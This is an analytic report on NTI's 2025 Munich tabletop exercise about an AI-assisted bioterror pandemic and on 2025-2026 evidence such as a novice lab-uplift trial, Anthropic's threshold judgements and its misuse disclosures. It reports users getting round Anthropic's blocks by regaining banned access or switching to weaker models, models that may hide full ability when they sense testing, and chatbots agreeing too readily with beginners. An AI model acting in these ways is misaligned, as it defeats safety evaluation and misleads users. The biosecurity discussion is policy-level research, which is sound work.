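Anyone continuing the calculation would also have to decide whether vaccinated people could still catch the virus and pass it on. The vaccine completely prevents infection in the text of the appendix, whereas the table of inputs lists it only as completely preventing severe illness. Vaccinated people would be safe either way, but if the vaccine did not stop transmission, people still waiting for a dose would face a higher risk, and at 4 million doses a day some would wait for years.

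## What the participants concluded in February 2025 and where they disagreed

NTI scheduled the exercise for 13 February 2025, the day before the main conference opened. Moniz and Ischinger chaired it, and Severance and colleagues list 14 other participants.

| Main field | Participants |
|---|---|
| International security | Graham Allison (Harvard University), Daniel Poneman (Atlantic Council), Joan Rohlfing (NTI), Xiao Qian (Tsinghua University), Juan Zarate (Center for Strategic and International Studies) |
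| Health and biosecurity | Elizabeth Cameron (Brown University), Gerald Epstein (RAND), Jane Halton (CEPI), Roman Woelfel (Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology) |
| DNA synthesis | James Diggans and Emily LeProust (Twist Bioscience) |
| AI | Bryan Rich (Accenture), Brian Tse (Concordia AI) |
| Other | Callam Fletcher (Asia Leader Series) |

Rich leads AI work for health, government and defence clients at the consulting firm Accenture, and Tse founded Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. Nobody on the list worked for a frontier AI developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. LeProust was chief executive of Twist Bioscience, an American company that makes custom DNA, and Diggans ran its biosecurity programme. Diggans also chaired the International Gene Synthesis Consortium that year, according to SynBioBeta's *James Diggans*.

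Several participants had close ties to the host, NTI. Rohlfing was its president at the time. Cameron was lead author of NTI's reports on the 2019 and 2020 exercises, and CSIS's biography *Elizabeth "Beth" Cameron* calls her "an architect" of NTI's biology programme. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* lists Diggans and Tse as members of an expert group that NTI set up in 2024. According to NTI's *Report Launch*, Cameron, Diggans and Tse also joined NTI staff to present the results.

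### What the choice of participants could affect

The participants could not change the story, but they influenced NTI's judgements about whether it was believable and which safeguards looked practical.

On the first point, NTI's finding refers to the views of "technical experts and counterterrorism professionals". Zarate is the only participant whose listed post concerns terrorism, although others may have worked on it, and few of the listed posts involve laboratory biology. The finding may still be right, but only a few specialists were behind each part of it.

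On the second, every safeguard the organisers proposed concerned biological design tools. The burden would fall mostly on the people who build and use these tools, but no major developer was there to say what the measures would cost or whether it would cooperate. The DNA industry, by contrast, was well represented, and the report presents it as an example for AI developers. The report does not name the speakers, so that praise may have come from Twist's own executives.

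NTI does consult AI developers in other settings. In autumn 2024 it brought major AI companies into working groups on safeguards, and two days before the Munich exercise it met model developers and government AI safety institutes in Paris, together with the research organisation RAND. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Paris participants wanted to move from broad scenarios to specific, measurable signs of danger. The Munich exercise was a broad scenario, though its participants also saw a need to discuss thresholds.

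### How serious they thought the threat was

The first of the report's six findings is that the scenario is plausible, would have very grave consequences and deserves action soon. Participants thought AI tools already available, or expected shortly, made the scenario technically realistic. From a security point of view, they worried about the combination of capable attackers, apocalyptic motives, weak controls on biology and health systems that could not contain an outbreak. They thought earlier groups with similar aims, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, had failed mainly because they lacked scientific expertise or because authorities stopped them in time. AI might supply some of the missing expertise.

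A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the American government on science, was more cautious. Its report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), found that no available AI tool could design a virus from scratch, that a lack of data limited what such tools could do with existing viruses, and that physical production remained a significant bottleneck. The Munich participants were also considering tools they expected soon, so the two findings don't flatly contradict each other. But a reader of only NTI's report could easily conclude that the tools of early 2025 were already good enough for the attack in the story, and the committee's assessment gives little support for that.

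The second finding is that AI is lowering barriers to biological weapons and raising the maximum harm they could do. The participants discussed the barriers at length, and some imagined chatbots soon directing both design tools and robotic laboratories with very little human oversight. On the maximum harm, the report offers little beyond the general claim that design tools could make enhanced or entirely new biological agents possible.

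### Who they thought should act

The third finding was that existing security arrangements cannot cope with AI-enabled biological threats, but that there are many points at which to intervene. Participants suggested monitoring supply chains, communications and financial transactions for malicious activity. They considered the step from a digital design to a physical substance especially important, and wanted controls there to cover equipment and laboratory access as well as DNA orders. They also worried that AI could weaken DNA synthesis screening, since many legitimate suppliers cannot afford to keep improving their checks.

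Participants wanted any new measure to focus on the most critical steps, fit the kind of attacker it was meant for, and draw on lessons from past regulation in other fields. One participant recommended looking at cryptocurrency, where regulators have had to learn to trace suspicious digital transactions. Participants thought the BWC and the WHO lacked the technical expertise and flexibility to handle AI, but most preferred improving existing bodies to creating entirely new regimes. They also warned that a hasty measure might make people feel safer without fixing the underlying weakness.

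No participant favoured a "wait and see" approach. This is not very surprising, since people who accept an invitation to discuss preventing a biological attack probably already think the subject matters, and by the last move the organisers had cast the participants as members of a commission investigating 60 million deaths. Participants could still reject individual measures, and most of them rejected one.

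The fourth finding is that developers of biological AI tools should lead in setting norms and building in safeguards, because they understand their models better than regulators do. Several participants cited the DNA industry's voluntary screening standards. They thought self-interest had helped there, since a company whose product contributed to a biological weapon could face lawsuits, penalties and a ruined reputation. They also saw two difficulties. Academic researchers, who build many of the tools, value open sharing, and AI may advance faster than a scientific community can agree on rules and enforce them. The second difficulty is serious for a plan that depends on the community acting first.

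In the fifth finding, participants called for an official international forum on the risks of AI in biology, which would analyse threats and discuss "red lines", levels of capability that would trigger immediate action. They did not want to create a new formal regime or give the work to bodies that lacked the expertise. It is hard to see what official forum would meet both conditions. NTI's own forum avoids the problem because it is unofficial, but for the same reason it cannot commit governments to anything.

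The last finding is that safeguards must not unduly limit beneficial science. Participants expected AI to help detect outbreaks, speed up vaccines and improve DNA synthesis screening. They also feared that strict controls would widen the gap between richer and poorer countries in research and pandemic readiness.

### Three disagreements about who gains from AI

The participants agreed that AI was lowering scientific barriers but disagreed about how much this mattered. Many emphasised that it could reduce the expertise needed to plan and design a pathogen. Others replied that an attacker would still need specialised materials and equipment, and the tacit knowledge to use them.

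The two positions are compatible, because one concerns planning and the other concerns practical work. The disagreement is over which of the two stops most groups. AI could greatly increase the number of dangerous groups if planning is the main obstacle, but a better chatbot changes much less if the obstacle is practical work, at least until automation takes over the manual steps. The National Academies' committee put more weight on the practical side, and in 2026 the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* still stressed that someone has to make and test an AI-generated design before anyone knows whether it works. Researchers have since tested parts of this question directly. The scenario provides little evidence either way, because its attackers are already skilled.

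Participants generally thought that a government could also use the same AI tools to strengthen a weapons programme, but one objected that governments seldom lack the expertise for biological weapons and therefore have less need of AI. This is a good argument that states need less help to acquire a weapon, but a state that can already make one might still want a more effective one. The participants saw no feasible way to stop a determined state from using AI in a biological weapons programme, except by influencing whether it wanted such weapons at all.

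One participant suggested that AI helps non-state attackers more with offence and states more with defence. A terrorist group starts with little expertise, so it has a lot to gain. A state that wanted biological weapons could probably build them already, so AI would help states more with detecting outbreaks, analysing new pathogens, developing vaccines and modelling how a disease might spread. On this view, AI would increase the number of possible attackers while making governments better at limiting the damage.

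Severance and colleagues record no reply to this, though there are fairly obvious objections. The argument compares who gains most from AI in each role, but does not show whether the world becomes safer overall. More attackers would mean more attempts, and better defences would make each one less deadly, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. The defensive gains also depend on governments paying for surveillance and vaccine factories in advance, which many cannot afford. In the scenario, researchers use AI to speed up work on a vaccine, but 60 million people die before distribution begins.

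### How they rated the six courses of action

In the third move, participants judged six ways to prevent the misuse of biological design tools by how effective and feasible each would be and how much it would hinder science. Severance and colleagues summarise the ratings in words, without scores or vote counts, and do not give some measures a clear rating on every criterion.

| Course of action | Effectiveness | Feasibility | Cost to science | Overall view |
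|---|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Moderate to high | Feasible | Low, if done properly | Most promising |
| Incentives | Promising, especially within countries | No clear rating | Low | Supported |
| Built-in screening | Medium to high | Medium | No clear rating | Valuable but immature |
| Codes of conduct | Doubtful | Fairly easy | No clear rating | Debated |
| Punitive measures | Disputed | Doubtful internationally | No clear rating | Sharply divided |
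| Controls on training data | Disputed | Low | High | Least support |

Managed access was the only measure with clearly favourable ratings on all three criteria. Some participants thought it could also ease the conflict with academic openness. Researchers share tools partly so that others can use, check and maintain them, and a managed system might still allow this. These participants wanted transparent rules, written with scientists' help, and a fair chance of access for researchers from every region. Participants gave the good ratings on the assumption that the system would be run properly. That is a large assumption, because none of them represented a major developer that would have to run one.

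Incentives include research grants, tax relief and faster regulatory approval for organisations that take biosecurity seriously. Participants thought these would work best within individual countries, where governments have direct influence over laboratories and companies. A funding agency could, for example, require grant recipients to follow biosecurity rules. This would be easier to apply to universities than to private companies that need no public money.

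With built-in screening, the design tool checks its own outputs and either refuses a dangerous one or refers it to a person for review. Most participants liked the idea, but several considered the technology immature, and one said current screening tools "aren't very good". The medium-to-high effectiveness rating therefore seems to describe what better screening might achieve in future.

Codes of conduct would be relatively easy to introduce, but participants questioned whether they would stop anyone determined to do harm. Several warned of "security theater", visible measures that reassure people without reducing the danger. Participants also strongly supported norms led by the scientific community, which is in some tension with these doubts. The two views are compatible if such norms are mainly meant to make well-intentioned developers more careful, which is useful but would not deter a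 group like KILL-9.

The participants disagreed most sharply about punitive measures, such as prosecution, sanctions and export controls. Supporters valued their deterrent effect, while sceptics doubted that countries would agree on how to enforce them. Some participants thought such measures could work only at the national level. Fines might deter a company, but the extremists in the scenario expect civilisation to collapse, so they have little reason to fear a trial.

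Controls on training data had the least support. Most participants wanted to reject them or explore them only in very limited circumstances. They pointed out that biological data is already spread across many public databases, and several feared that restrictions would hinder medical research.

That objection largely does not apply to the actual proposal, which the organisers had limited to data that was not yet public or that scientists would produce in future. Severance and colleagues acknowledge that there was little discussion of either. This matters because the National Academies' committee found that nobody had the data to train a model to design a new virus, and it considered new datasets the best early sign of new AI capabilities. The committee recommended monitoring what became available while making more biological data accessible to researchers, and did not conclude that governments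 should restrict such data. But its findings suggest that the participants should have discussed future data properly. Because they hardly did, their low rating is weak evidence of how they would have judged controls on it.

The participants' conclusions only partly matched NTI's earlier work. *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, which Carter and Wheeler wrote for NTI before the exercise, had recommended managed access and built-in safeguards, so the participants' support for managed access is not surprising. But the paper also suggested that developers might leave virus and toxin data out of their models' training data, which is close to the idea the participants liked least. Both approaches were still under discussion a year later, when *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) compared an NTI framework for managed access with a paper in *Science* on the governance of biological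 data.

### Whose recommendations they were

Severance and colleagues, not the 14 participants, made the report's four recommendations. They want governments, industry and philanthropists to fund research into safeguards for AI in biology, governments to establish institutes for AI safety and security, and international partners to share good practice through a global platform. They also recommend using AI to detect outbreaks, develop vaccines and identify people planning an attack.

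Most of the recommendations follow from the discussion. The research programme covers managed access, screening and incentives, all of which had at least qualified support, and the global platform resembles the forum the participants wanted. In recommending the platform, Severance and colleagues also say that NTI's own forum deserves more international backing. The national institutes may well be worth having, but the Munich discussion is not evidence that the participants wanted them. None of the six findings mentions them, and Severance and colleagues base the idea on commitments that ten countries and the European Union made at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

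### From "plausible" to "a near-term risk"

In its full wording, the first finding is that the scenario is plausible and "worthy of near-term action to prevent". NTI applies "near-term" to the risk rather than the action. Its page presenting the report gives the key takeaway of Severance and colleagues as "a plausible near-term risk", and an NTI post uses the same phrase. Euronews went a little further, reporting that the 14 experts considered the scenario "entirely plausible in the coming years".

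The change has some basis in the discussion, because participants called the threat realistic given the AI capabilities of the time and those they expected soon. But a scenario is plausible if nothing obvious rules it out, however rarely it would happen. Several participants placed this one among events that security professionals take seriously "despite their assumed low probability", a qualification that NTI's shorter versions leave out.

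Acting quickly can make sense even if an attack is unlikely. If the chance of a disaster on this scale were one in a thousand each year, the average loss would be 60,000 lives a year, and fairly expensive precautions would be worthwhile. The case for action would depend on the size of the disaster and how well the precautions worked, and would not require believing that an attack was coming soon.

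In a separate study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The disaster in the Munich scenario was far larger. Later in 2025, three of the Munich participants, Cameron, Diggans and Tse, signed NTI's more carefully worded *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*. According to the statement, using AI to design pathogens worse than those in nature could become feasible within a few years if safeguards remain inadequate, although "the timeline is uncertain".

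## Evidence from 2025 and 2026 on whether AI makes such an attack easier

The Munich participants disagreed about how much a lack of practical skill would hold back an attacker who had good AI advice. Four months after the exercise, the American non-profit Active Site began testing part of that question. It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of biology tasks and let half of them use AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports no significant difference between the groups in how many people completed the core tasks.

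### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the rest of the internet, and 76 to a group that had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first took a four-hour course on using chatbots. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions, with safety training but no scientific instruction. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

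The tasks were harmless, but they used skills that someone would need to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Before the trial began, the researchers chose completion of three core tasks as their main measure. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without.

| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
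| Forecast by subject experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

So few people succeeded that the result is hard to interpret. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from AI cutting a beginner's chances by three quarters to AI multiplying them by more than two and a half. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

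On the secondary measures, the group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest gap was in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing outside the body), where 69 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 63 per cent, a statistically significant difference. Hong and colleagues also divided most of the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

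The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It does fit the rest of the data, in which AI helped people start tasks and make progress but did not often help them finish.

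Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot. Between the second and eighth weeks, those with AI became less confident that it was helping, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped.

### How far the trial's result applies

The trial was easier than a real attempt in several ways. The organisers gave participants a laboratory, equipment and a stock of materials that included the ones they needed. Participants never had to combine the tasks into one project, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents. Hong and colleagues warn that even a successful participant might not be able to set up a laboratory or carry out a whole project alone.

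A determined attacker might also do better than these volunteers, who could not study outside the sessions and had to stop after eight weeks. Some volunteers hardly used the chatbots. More training might have helped, although those who used AI most did no better at cell culture than the others.

Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the developers of the models participants used, funded the trial. AI companies have an interest in a finding that their products give beginners little help. The funders commented on the design but did not control it, and the researchers publicly registered their main measure before they began, which makes it hard to adjust a result afterwards.

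The age of the models is a bigger limitation. When the trial started in June 2025, participants had Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. GPT-5 arrived in August, about two weeks before the trial ended. All of these models were slightly newer than those available during the Munich exercise, so the trial is good evidence about the chatbots that the exercise's participants had in mind. By December 2026 the models were several generations old. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst that the most advanced models could do.

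### Why AI does so much better on written tests

The same models looked far more capable on a written test. In spring 2025 SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, introduced a test of practical problem-solving in virology, whose questions expert virologists found difficult even with internet access. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94 per cent of the experts, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. The beginners in the laboratory trial could use o3 whenever they liked, but few completed the core tasks.

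The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also found mixed results. According to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026), the institute reported in December 2025 that leading models had passed its expert benchmark on open-ended biology questions. The models still struggled to design a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use as a tool, from start to finish. The institute cautioned that results from controlled tests might not carry over to real work.

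Part of the explanation is that experts write the test questions, so the relevant details have already been chosen and put in the right technical terms. A beginner with a failed experiment may not know which details are relevant or recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, chatbots gave useful instructions for routine procedures but often made mistakes when analysing genetic sequences, and beginners were poorly placed to notice.

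Tacit knowledge accounts for another part. A video can show what a healthy dish of cells looks like or how to hold an instrument, which probably explains YouTube's popularity. A laboratory project also fails if any essential step fails, unlike an exam, where each answer is marked separately. Someone with a 90% chance of getting each of ten steps right will complete all ten at the first attempt only about a third of the time.

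High test scores are still informative. Jasper Götting, who worked on SecureBio's test, told Transformer that people may call some knowledge "tacit" because they can connect its scattered pieces only after years of experience. A model trained on thousands of written accounts may be able to connect them without that experience. On this view, some of what looks like manual skill is knowledge that AI can supply to anyone who can describe the problem properly.

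### What trained attackers would gain

Even a perfect trial with beginners would test only part of the Munich scenario, because KILL-9 includes trained virologists. They would already have much of the practical skill the volunteers lacked, and would know what to ask a chatbot and when to distrust it. Hong and colleagues suggest this difference may explain why other researchers have found AI helpful to trained scientists.

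There is less public evidence about experts. Google asked specialists to try to get help with biological threats from Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.6. Transformer reports that models generally sped up experts' research but tended to confuse beginners, partly by agreeing with them too readily. The magazine article *Bio hazards* reports that biology experts testing Anthropic's Mythos model used it to draw up plans for a catastrophic attack, and that evaluators found flaws in even the best plans.

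These results suggest that AI saves experts time, but no public experiment settles whether it also lets them do things they couldn't do without it.

Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed worried more about sophisticated attackers than about beginners, which is consistent with the trial. The trial's result for undergraduates is therefore little reassurance about a group like KILL-9. It also means that far fewer people could pose this kind of threat than can use a chatbot.

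### AI-designed viruses and proteins

The National Academies committee's finding that no AI tool could design a virus from scratch is now partly out of date. In August 2026, scientists at Stanford University announced that they had used AI to design 16 new viruses and had made them in the laboratory. The viruses infect bacteria, not people, and might eventually help treat bacterial diseases. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026) argues that governments should build layered defences now, before the capabilities behind AI-enabled weapons become undeniably advanced.

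The Stanford result shows that AI can produce a complete set of genetic instructions for a working virus, which is an advance towards the kind of capability the Munich participants expected. But scientists can learn little from a virus that works in bacteria about whether AI could design one that spreads between people and makes them severely ill. For human viruses, the Stanford work also doesn't remove the other two obstacles the committee identified, scarce data and physical production.

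A design is also only a prediction until someone makes and tests it, and computers cannot reliably predict how a virus would spread among people. The Munich scenario leaves out this uncertainty because it starts with a virus that already has the properties its creators wanted. In early 2026, the experts who spoke to Transformer doubted that even the best virologists, using the AI of the time, could create a highly lethal and contagious virus to order. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, said he was not sure how far away that ability was and found the uncertainty very worrying.

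Protein design is more mature, and its medical benefits are easier to see. It is less direct evidence for a scenario like the Munich exercise's because proteins cannot reproduce. A harmful protein might poison the people exposed to it but could not start a pandemic by itself.

These tools remain hard for most people to use. The Transformer journalist who tried AlphaFold's public database has a doctorate in neuroscience and still struggled to interpret the results. Severance and colleagues had predicted that chatbots would run the software for users, and in early 2026 Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expected this to happen over the next few years. Two of the misuse cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 involved scientists using Claude in computational work on toxins, so for experts the change had already begun by early 2026 or soon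 afterwards.

### How Anthropic judges its own models

Anthropic's results against its capability thresholds have become steadily harder to interpret as its models have improved. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against helping with certain weapons-related tasks, which it described as a precaution. OpenAI was similarly cautious that December, when it called GPT-5.2 "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm.

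In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), Anthropic now judges that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. It no longer gives that assurance about its current models, because the evidence has become uncertain. The 2025 precautions are consistent with this view because they were mainly meant to stop beginners from recreating known weapons.

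Anthropic treats the two concerns as separate threats in its risk reporting and has a threshold for each. The lower threshold covers chemical and biological weapons that already exist, and the higher one covers new ones. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold in its system card, the document of test results released with the model. In November it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with that judgement in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance.

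KILL-9's virus is new, so the higher threshold is closer to the Munich scenario. Anthropic's judgement on Mythos 5.2 is therefore some evidence that even the strongest chatbots of late 2026 fell short of what the scenario requires. This evidence is limited, partly because Anthropic was assessing its own product. Models have also become better at recognising when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to know whether they are showing their full ability. And the fictional extremists relied on specialised design tools, which Anthropic's judgement of a chatbot doesn't cover.

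Reaching the lower threshold does not prove that a model has helped anyone make a weapon either. Writing about the earlier Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it was not sure how uplift on a test would translate to the real world, and the laboratory trial gives good reason for that doubt.

### Five cases of possible misuse

Anthropic's September report is unusual because it describes real users, whereas tests of what a model can do don't show who wants to use it. To the company's knowledge, no private firm had previously published evidence of potential misuse of its products to develop biological weapons.

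The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and includes five biological cases. All five involved working scientists who hid their location because Anthropic does not serve their countries. Three cases concerned virus research and two concerned toxins. Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and did not claim that they intended harm.

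In the first case, scientists asked for help with a funding application for research that would make a virus more harmful, and they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic's filters blocked the requests. The company banned the accounts behind the service the scientists used, but the service's operator regained access within days. Later documents suggested that the research was going ahead.

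In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about experiments on a different virus. Anthropic's safeguards blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only weaker ones, and the company judged that the help was limited and mostly clerical. A third user had Claude Opus 5 write a complete application for virus research, including the central hypothesis and experimental design, in about an hour. The toxin research in the last two cases had largely medical aims, although some of the results could have been harmful.

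The help in these cases ranged from editing to real scientific assistance. Anthropic does not consider the cases evidence that an AI-assisted attack is imminent. It also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before publication, called the findings "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI, according to Volz in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. But Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told Volz that the company did not know whether even the research at the military institute was meant for a weapon. Kaelber (2026) observes in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that the disclosures nevertheless added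 to the argument over whether to slow AI development.

The cases bear on a disagreement at Munich, where one participant argued that governments have less need of AI because they seldom lack biological expertise. The people in these cases were trained scientists, several of them with state support, and they went to considerable trouble to use an American chatbot, so they evidently found it useful. The chatbot didn't necessarily give them abilities they lacked, since people also go to some trouble for tools that only save time.

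None of the five cases involved a terrorist group. They resemble the Munich story mainly because the work was hard to classify. KILL-9 posed as a biotechnology start-up, and the scientists in Anthropic's report were doing research that could have had a legitimate purpose. A company that sees only a user's requests often cannot tell whether the work is legitimate, so the five published cases are not a count of attempted weapons programmes. The true number on Anthropic's systems could be zero. It could also be higher than five, because the company can report only what it detected.

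### MI5's warning

Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, warned in his annual speech on 13 October 2026 that AI could "change the stakes" on biological weapons, according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026). Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026) lists AI alongside hostile states among the threats he described.

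EconoTimes reports that McCallum also said the outcome he feared had not happened. MI5 had set up an AI Threat Assessment Centre that year, drawing on the AI Security Institute and other agencies. The head of MI5 may have secret information about people trying to use AI in this way, but the public reports of his speech give no example. His warning shows that a government with access to such information takes the possibility seriously, but outsiders cannot judge from it how likely it is.

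### Aum Shinrikyo and the dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt the threat often cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Aum had also tried to make biological weapons, and Bleek's *Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons efforts* describes its programme as the most extensive uncovered outside a government. The cult had money, facilities, scientifically trained members and leaders willing to kill on a large scale, but its biological programme failed repeatedly. Sceptics therefore doubt that other terrorist groups could succeed.

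They can also point to how rare such attacks are. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Transformer that there had been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. American universities alone award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences a year, so plenty of people have relevant training. The deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. The FBI concluded that the sender was a government scientist with access to secure laboratories.

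How reassuring this is depends on why attacks are rare. If hardly anyone wants to carry one out, AI changes little. But if some people want to and lack the skill, a tool that supplied it could make attacks more common. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, fears the second possibility. The historical record fits both explanations, and Batalis herself said that with so few attacks, it is hard to tell whether lack of knowledge is the main barrier.

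Terrorists have generally preferred simple, reliable methods such as guns, bombs and vehicles, which supports the sceptics' view. But they adopt AI when it suits them. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge University, interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and reported in July 2026 that the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though none of the uses she reported involved biological weapons.

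Other researchers dispute that tacit knowledge is much of a barrier. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that people can put much more of the necessary knowledge into words than the theory of tacit knowledge allows. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed difficult chemical work and built a bomb. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 and concluded that the models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. In their view, safety assessments that treat tacit knowledge as a barrier create a false sense of security.

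The Norwegian case shows that a determined person can sometimes learn difficult practical work alone. But Brent and McKelvey chose a man who succeeded, and one success does not show how many others tried and failed. His work was also in chemistry, so it is an imperfect guide to work with living organisms. They judged the AI models on the quality of their written advice and did not test whether anyone could follow it. Hong and colleagues tested this with newer models and harmless tasks, and found that most beginners could not finish. However, their volunteers were ordinary students who had eight weeks, while Brent and McKelvey are concerned with people who have a much stronger motive.

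SecureBio's scientists take a similar position. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors (2026) draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience to argue that attackers' inexperience is a weak basis for a security strategy. Such a barrier may stop most people and still be a poor one to rely on, because governments do not control it and AI may be weakening it.

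Marshall and Juelich discussed Aum in an article in War on the Rocks on 20 November 2026. They had heard law enforcement and security specialists cite the cult's failure as proof that people exaggerate the risk of bioterrorism. They replied that members with a scientific education did not necessarily have the specific knowledge the work required, according to a Russian summary by Ovchinsky (2026), in *ИИ и биотерроризм*. They also argued that the cult's organisation kept it from making good use of the knowledge it had. If they are right, Aum's failure shows the limits of one peculiar organisation more than those of any group with money and scientists.

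This is a fair criticism of the usual argument. Aum is a single case, and its many failures are not independent tests, because the same people in the same organisation were behind all of them. Several Munich participants had reasoned similarly when they suggested that AI might supply the expertise that earlier groups lacked. It is less clear that AI would fix the problems of a badly run organisation, since a cult's members would still have to agree on what to do with the advice.

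According to Bleek, Aum kept trying despite repeated failure. A group willing to persist for years may need only modest help, so an average improvement that looks small in an eight-week trial could matter more to that group than to a trial volunteer.

The trial offers some support to each side. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because it depends on skills people traditionally learn from a mentor, but more than half of the beginners without AI managed it, so tacit knowledge was a weaker barrier on that task than the experts had assumed. The core tasks as a whole were much harder than the experts had assumed, and 144 of the 153 participants did not complete them. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, nevertheless thinks the few successes should not be dismissed, according to *Bio hazards*. They came from people with almost no experience, using models that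 developers have since replaced.

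## The proposed safeguards and what became of them by December 2026

Severance and colleagues set no deadlines or budgets for their four recommendations, so progress is hard to measure. A year after publication, NTI itself had done much of the work on managed access. The biggest change in official policy was to DNA synthesis screening, which none of the four recommendations directly covers.

### Research on guardrails

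The first recommendation is to fund research into safeguards such as managed access and built-in screening. Researchers would also regularly check whether existing safeguards still worked and watch for developments likely in the next two to five years. Governments could help through grants, tax credits or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it.

Safeguards resulting from research might have stopped KILL-9, though the research alone would not have. In the story, the group uses three kinds of biological AI tool, and nobody asks who its members are or why they want the tools.

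In 2024 Carter and Wheeler called for a written framework for managed access. NTI published one in January 2026, with money from Sentinel Bio, which also helped to fund the laboratory trial with beginners. According to Yassif, NTI has also developed a new screening method for design tools and a standard way of recording what an AI-designed sequence is meant to do, so that DNA makers can check it. The work is useful, but it comes from the organisation that made the recommendation and gives little indication of whether governments took it up.

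### How managed access would work

Carter and Butchello set out the framework in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). They studied six organisations that had tried or considered managed access, interviewed 15 experts and held a workshop in September 2025. Under the framework, the checks on a user depend on how much harm the tool could do and how much of the tool the user would receive.

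A full model consists of its code, its training data and its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Someone who has the code and weights can run the model privately, alter it, remove its safeguards and pass on copies. The developer can instead keep the model on its own computers and let users send requests. Carter and Butchello allow looser checks for this hosted access, because the developer can see how people use the model and cut them off.

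| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use a hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

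Their example of a level 1 tool predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. A level 4 tool might be trained on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and make predictions that scientists have confirmed in new experiments. Ideally, developers would assign the levels with help from biosecurity experts, but many have no access to such experts, and nobody has established a standard method. Carter and Butchello expect relatively few tools to belong in the top two levels.

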